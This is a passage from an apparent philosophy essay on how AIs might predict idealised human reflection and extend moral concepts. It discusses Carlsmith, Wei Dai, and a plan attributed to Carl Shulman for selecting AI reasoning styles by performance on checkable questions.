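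Researchers could partially test this disagreement by training a model only on texts written before 1963, when Gettier published his cases, and seeing whether it accepts his argument and whether it can come up with anything similar. The test would use a kind of problem that people at the time had barely noticed. Success on several discoveries of this kind would be good evidence for the commenter's approach, but it would not fully answer Wei Dai, because the researchers could only choose discoveries that people have already made.

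### Choosing among idealisations

Even if a predictor could correctly forecast the outcome of any process of reflection, the clerk would still have to choose a process. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), Carlsmith examined this choice under the view that something is valuable for a person if, and because, she would value it after idealisation. On this view, the idealised verdict isn't evidence of some further truth, so the clerk can't choose a process by asking which is most likely to lead to the truth.

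Some corrections are easy. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a simple robot without feelings. If he knew, he would stop wanting this. Other cases are harder. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist would call this brainwashing before reading the novel, but afterwards she would say it had opened her eyes. Someone has to decide whether an ideal process of reflection includes reading it.

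Giving people full information is the most attractive of the ways Carlsmith considered to settle such questions, but it has several problems. Anyone who knew everything would not be much like an ordinary person. Carlsmith imagined a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with tiny mirrored machines that compute something he can explain only as a bit like happiness. The present Joe, who would have chosen puppies, can't tell whether this "galaxy Joe" has discovered something precious or gone badly wrong. People may also reach different conclusions depending on the order in which they learn the facts. And someone who knew all the facts would still need a way to weigh a principle against an intuition that conflicts with it.

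If the clerk asks her how she would like to reflect, she may be as divided about that as she is about Transplant, and relying on her answer treats her present views about reflection as beyond criticism. Using the process she would choose *after* reflecting would be circular. Her approval after reflecting would also be too weak a test, because someone brainwashed into wanting only paperclips might well approve of the brainwashing. Adding more checks doesn't obviously help, because if ten copies of her should think for a thousand years, one can ask why it shouldn't be a hundred copies for a million.

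The choice of process might not matter much, because many different processes might converge, or at least share some conclusions. Carlsmith, for example, doubts that many of his possible idealised selves would want to eat as many bricks as they could. A predictor could therefore have a modest use. The clerk could specify a dozen reasonable processes and report how many of them would end with the respondent condemning the surgeon. It would be worth knowing if all twelve did, or if only six did. But if moral truth doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes, all twelve could agree and still be wrong, since they all start with the same person.

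Wei Dai has come to doubt that people make good starting points for reflection. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, he argues that we are bad at philosophy, overestimate how good we are at it, care a lot about status, and are easily misled by plausible arguments, and that more time to think might not fix these flaws. He takes hope from the progress humanity has somehow made on them over very long periods, and wants to preserve the conditions in which it happened. The philosopher Toby Ord, who has argued that humanity should reflect for a long time before making irreversible choices, replied that he saw this correction as part of that reflection.

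One commenter thought that moral progress came largely from many people with different blind spots pointing out each other's errors. If so, a predictor would have to forecast a society's arguments over generations rather than start by modelling a single brain. The commenter and another reader also disagreed about whether an idealised verdict can be wrong. The commenter compared reflection to factorising an enormous number, where even the best method someone can think of may miss a factor. The other reader objected that a number has definite factors whatever method one uses, whereas values may have no correct answer apart from the process.

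### Extending concepts to new cases

The choice matters in practice if AIs have to apply human concepts to situations that no human has faced. In his 2026 essay on human-like philosophy, Carlsmith compares this to what philosophers do when they ask whether "knowledge" covers Gettier's cases. For example, an AI that tries to be honest may know so much about how its listeners will react that ordinary ideas of honesty don't settle what it should say. Carlsmith wants AIs to extend such concepts in ways that people would endorse on reflection.

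He calls this human-like philosophy rather than correct philosophy because there may be no objectively correct way to do it. For example, our existing moral practices may not settle whether it is permissible to use pigs in medical experiments. People could extend those practices either way and still care which way an AI chose. Intelligent aliens might reach the same conclusions as we do about whether a new technology is safe, since they would eventually see whether they were right, but extend ethical concepts quite differently. Teaching an AI to do human-like philosophy may therefore be more like raising someone in a culture than teaching mathematics.

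If he is right, predicting what people would conclude after reflection requires a lot of information specific to humans. An apparent bias in human judgment might survive reflection and be part of what we want the AI to learn, and general rules of good reasoning wouldn't identify it.

Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced AIs to be able to predict how people would extend their concepts. He is more worried about whether the AIs will be disposed to reason that way themselves. Wei Dai is less sure that AIs will be able to make these predictions. In a comment on the essay, he warned that AIs might seem philosophically competent while lacking important parts of human philosophy. He added that people's ways of doing philosophy differ so much that many must be wrong. An AI would have to impose one tradition on everyone, reproduce the whole range, or find a compromise, and none of these appealed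 to him.

Part of Carlsmith's answer is that AIs don't have to get everything right. It doesn't take subtle philosophy to see that an AI shouldn't kill everyone or lie about its motives. Borderline cases may also matter less, because whatever makes it unclear that a self-copying computer pattern is alive may also make its "life" less valuable. But he thinks small differences in how an AI extends the concept of manipulation could matter enormously.

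### Testing methods where answers are known

Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, has a plan that would test ways of reasoning instead of predicting what people would conclude after reflection. As Bentham's Bulldog reports it, developers would train many superintelligent AIs with different "epistemic constitutions", or general approaches to reasoning. One might trust intuitions about cases, another might prefer abstract principles, and a third might give more weight to simplicity than to fit. The developers would see which AIs did best on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, the physical sciences and forecasting, then ask those AIs philosophical questions whose answers nobody can check.

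The plan is more promising than one that relies only on people's approval, because the tests are independent of what the judges already believe. It should eliminate many bad reasoning habits. An AI that counts ten reports from one source as ten separate pieces of evidence will make poor forecasts, and it would make the same mistake with ten verdicts that come from one feeling of disgust. Overfitting and overconfidence would also lower its scores.

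It is less clear that we can use the plan to decide how much to trust moral intuitions. The assumed error rate determined which of the two earlier theories of the respondent's 100 verdicts won, and success in physics does not reveal the right rate for ethics. An AI that largely ignores untrained intuitions might do very well in physics, where experiments can replace them, but in ethics it might have almost nothing left to reason from. Mathematics is a better comparison because it also relies more on thought than on experiment. But an AI that does best on mathematical questions might not do best on forecasting, and whether ethics is more like mathematics or forecasting is itself a philosophical question whose answer nobody can check.

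In his 2021 essay, Carlsmith raised a similar doubt about applying scientific standards to ethics. Simplicity may be a virtue in physics because the truth there is often simple, but he saw no reason for ethics to favor simplicity if there is no independent truth about value. A moral realist can avoid this version of the objection, but still needs some reason to think that moral truth resembles physical truth.

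Bentham's Bulldog also admits that good reasoning may not be enough without the right starting intuitions. Careful reflection might make an AI's beliefs consistent but leave them wrong. Kelly and McGrath's believer in occasional random killing, for instance, could be an excellent physicist. Bentham's Bulldog replies that training a superintelligence might give it accurate intuitions anyway, because it wouldn't share common human biases, such as neglecting the size of a problem we can't picture. This may be right about biases that also cause errors on checkable questions. But a bias that affects only moral verdicts wouldn't lower the AI's test scores, so selecting for high scores wouldn't remove it.

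As a further safeguard, the post recommends combining the views of several AIs with the best constitutions, in the hope that their errors will cancel out and their shared views will be close to the truth. But the post also predicts that AIs will pick up many human intuitions from the human writing they train on, and combining their views wouldn't remove a mistake they had all learned from that writing.
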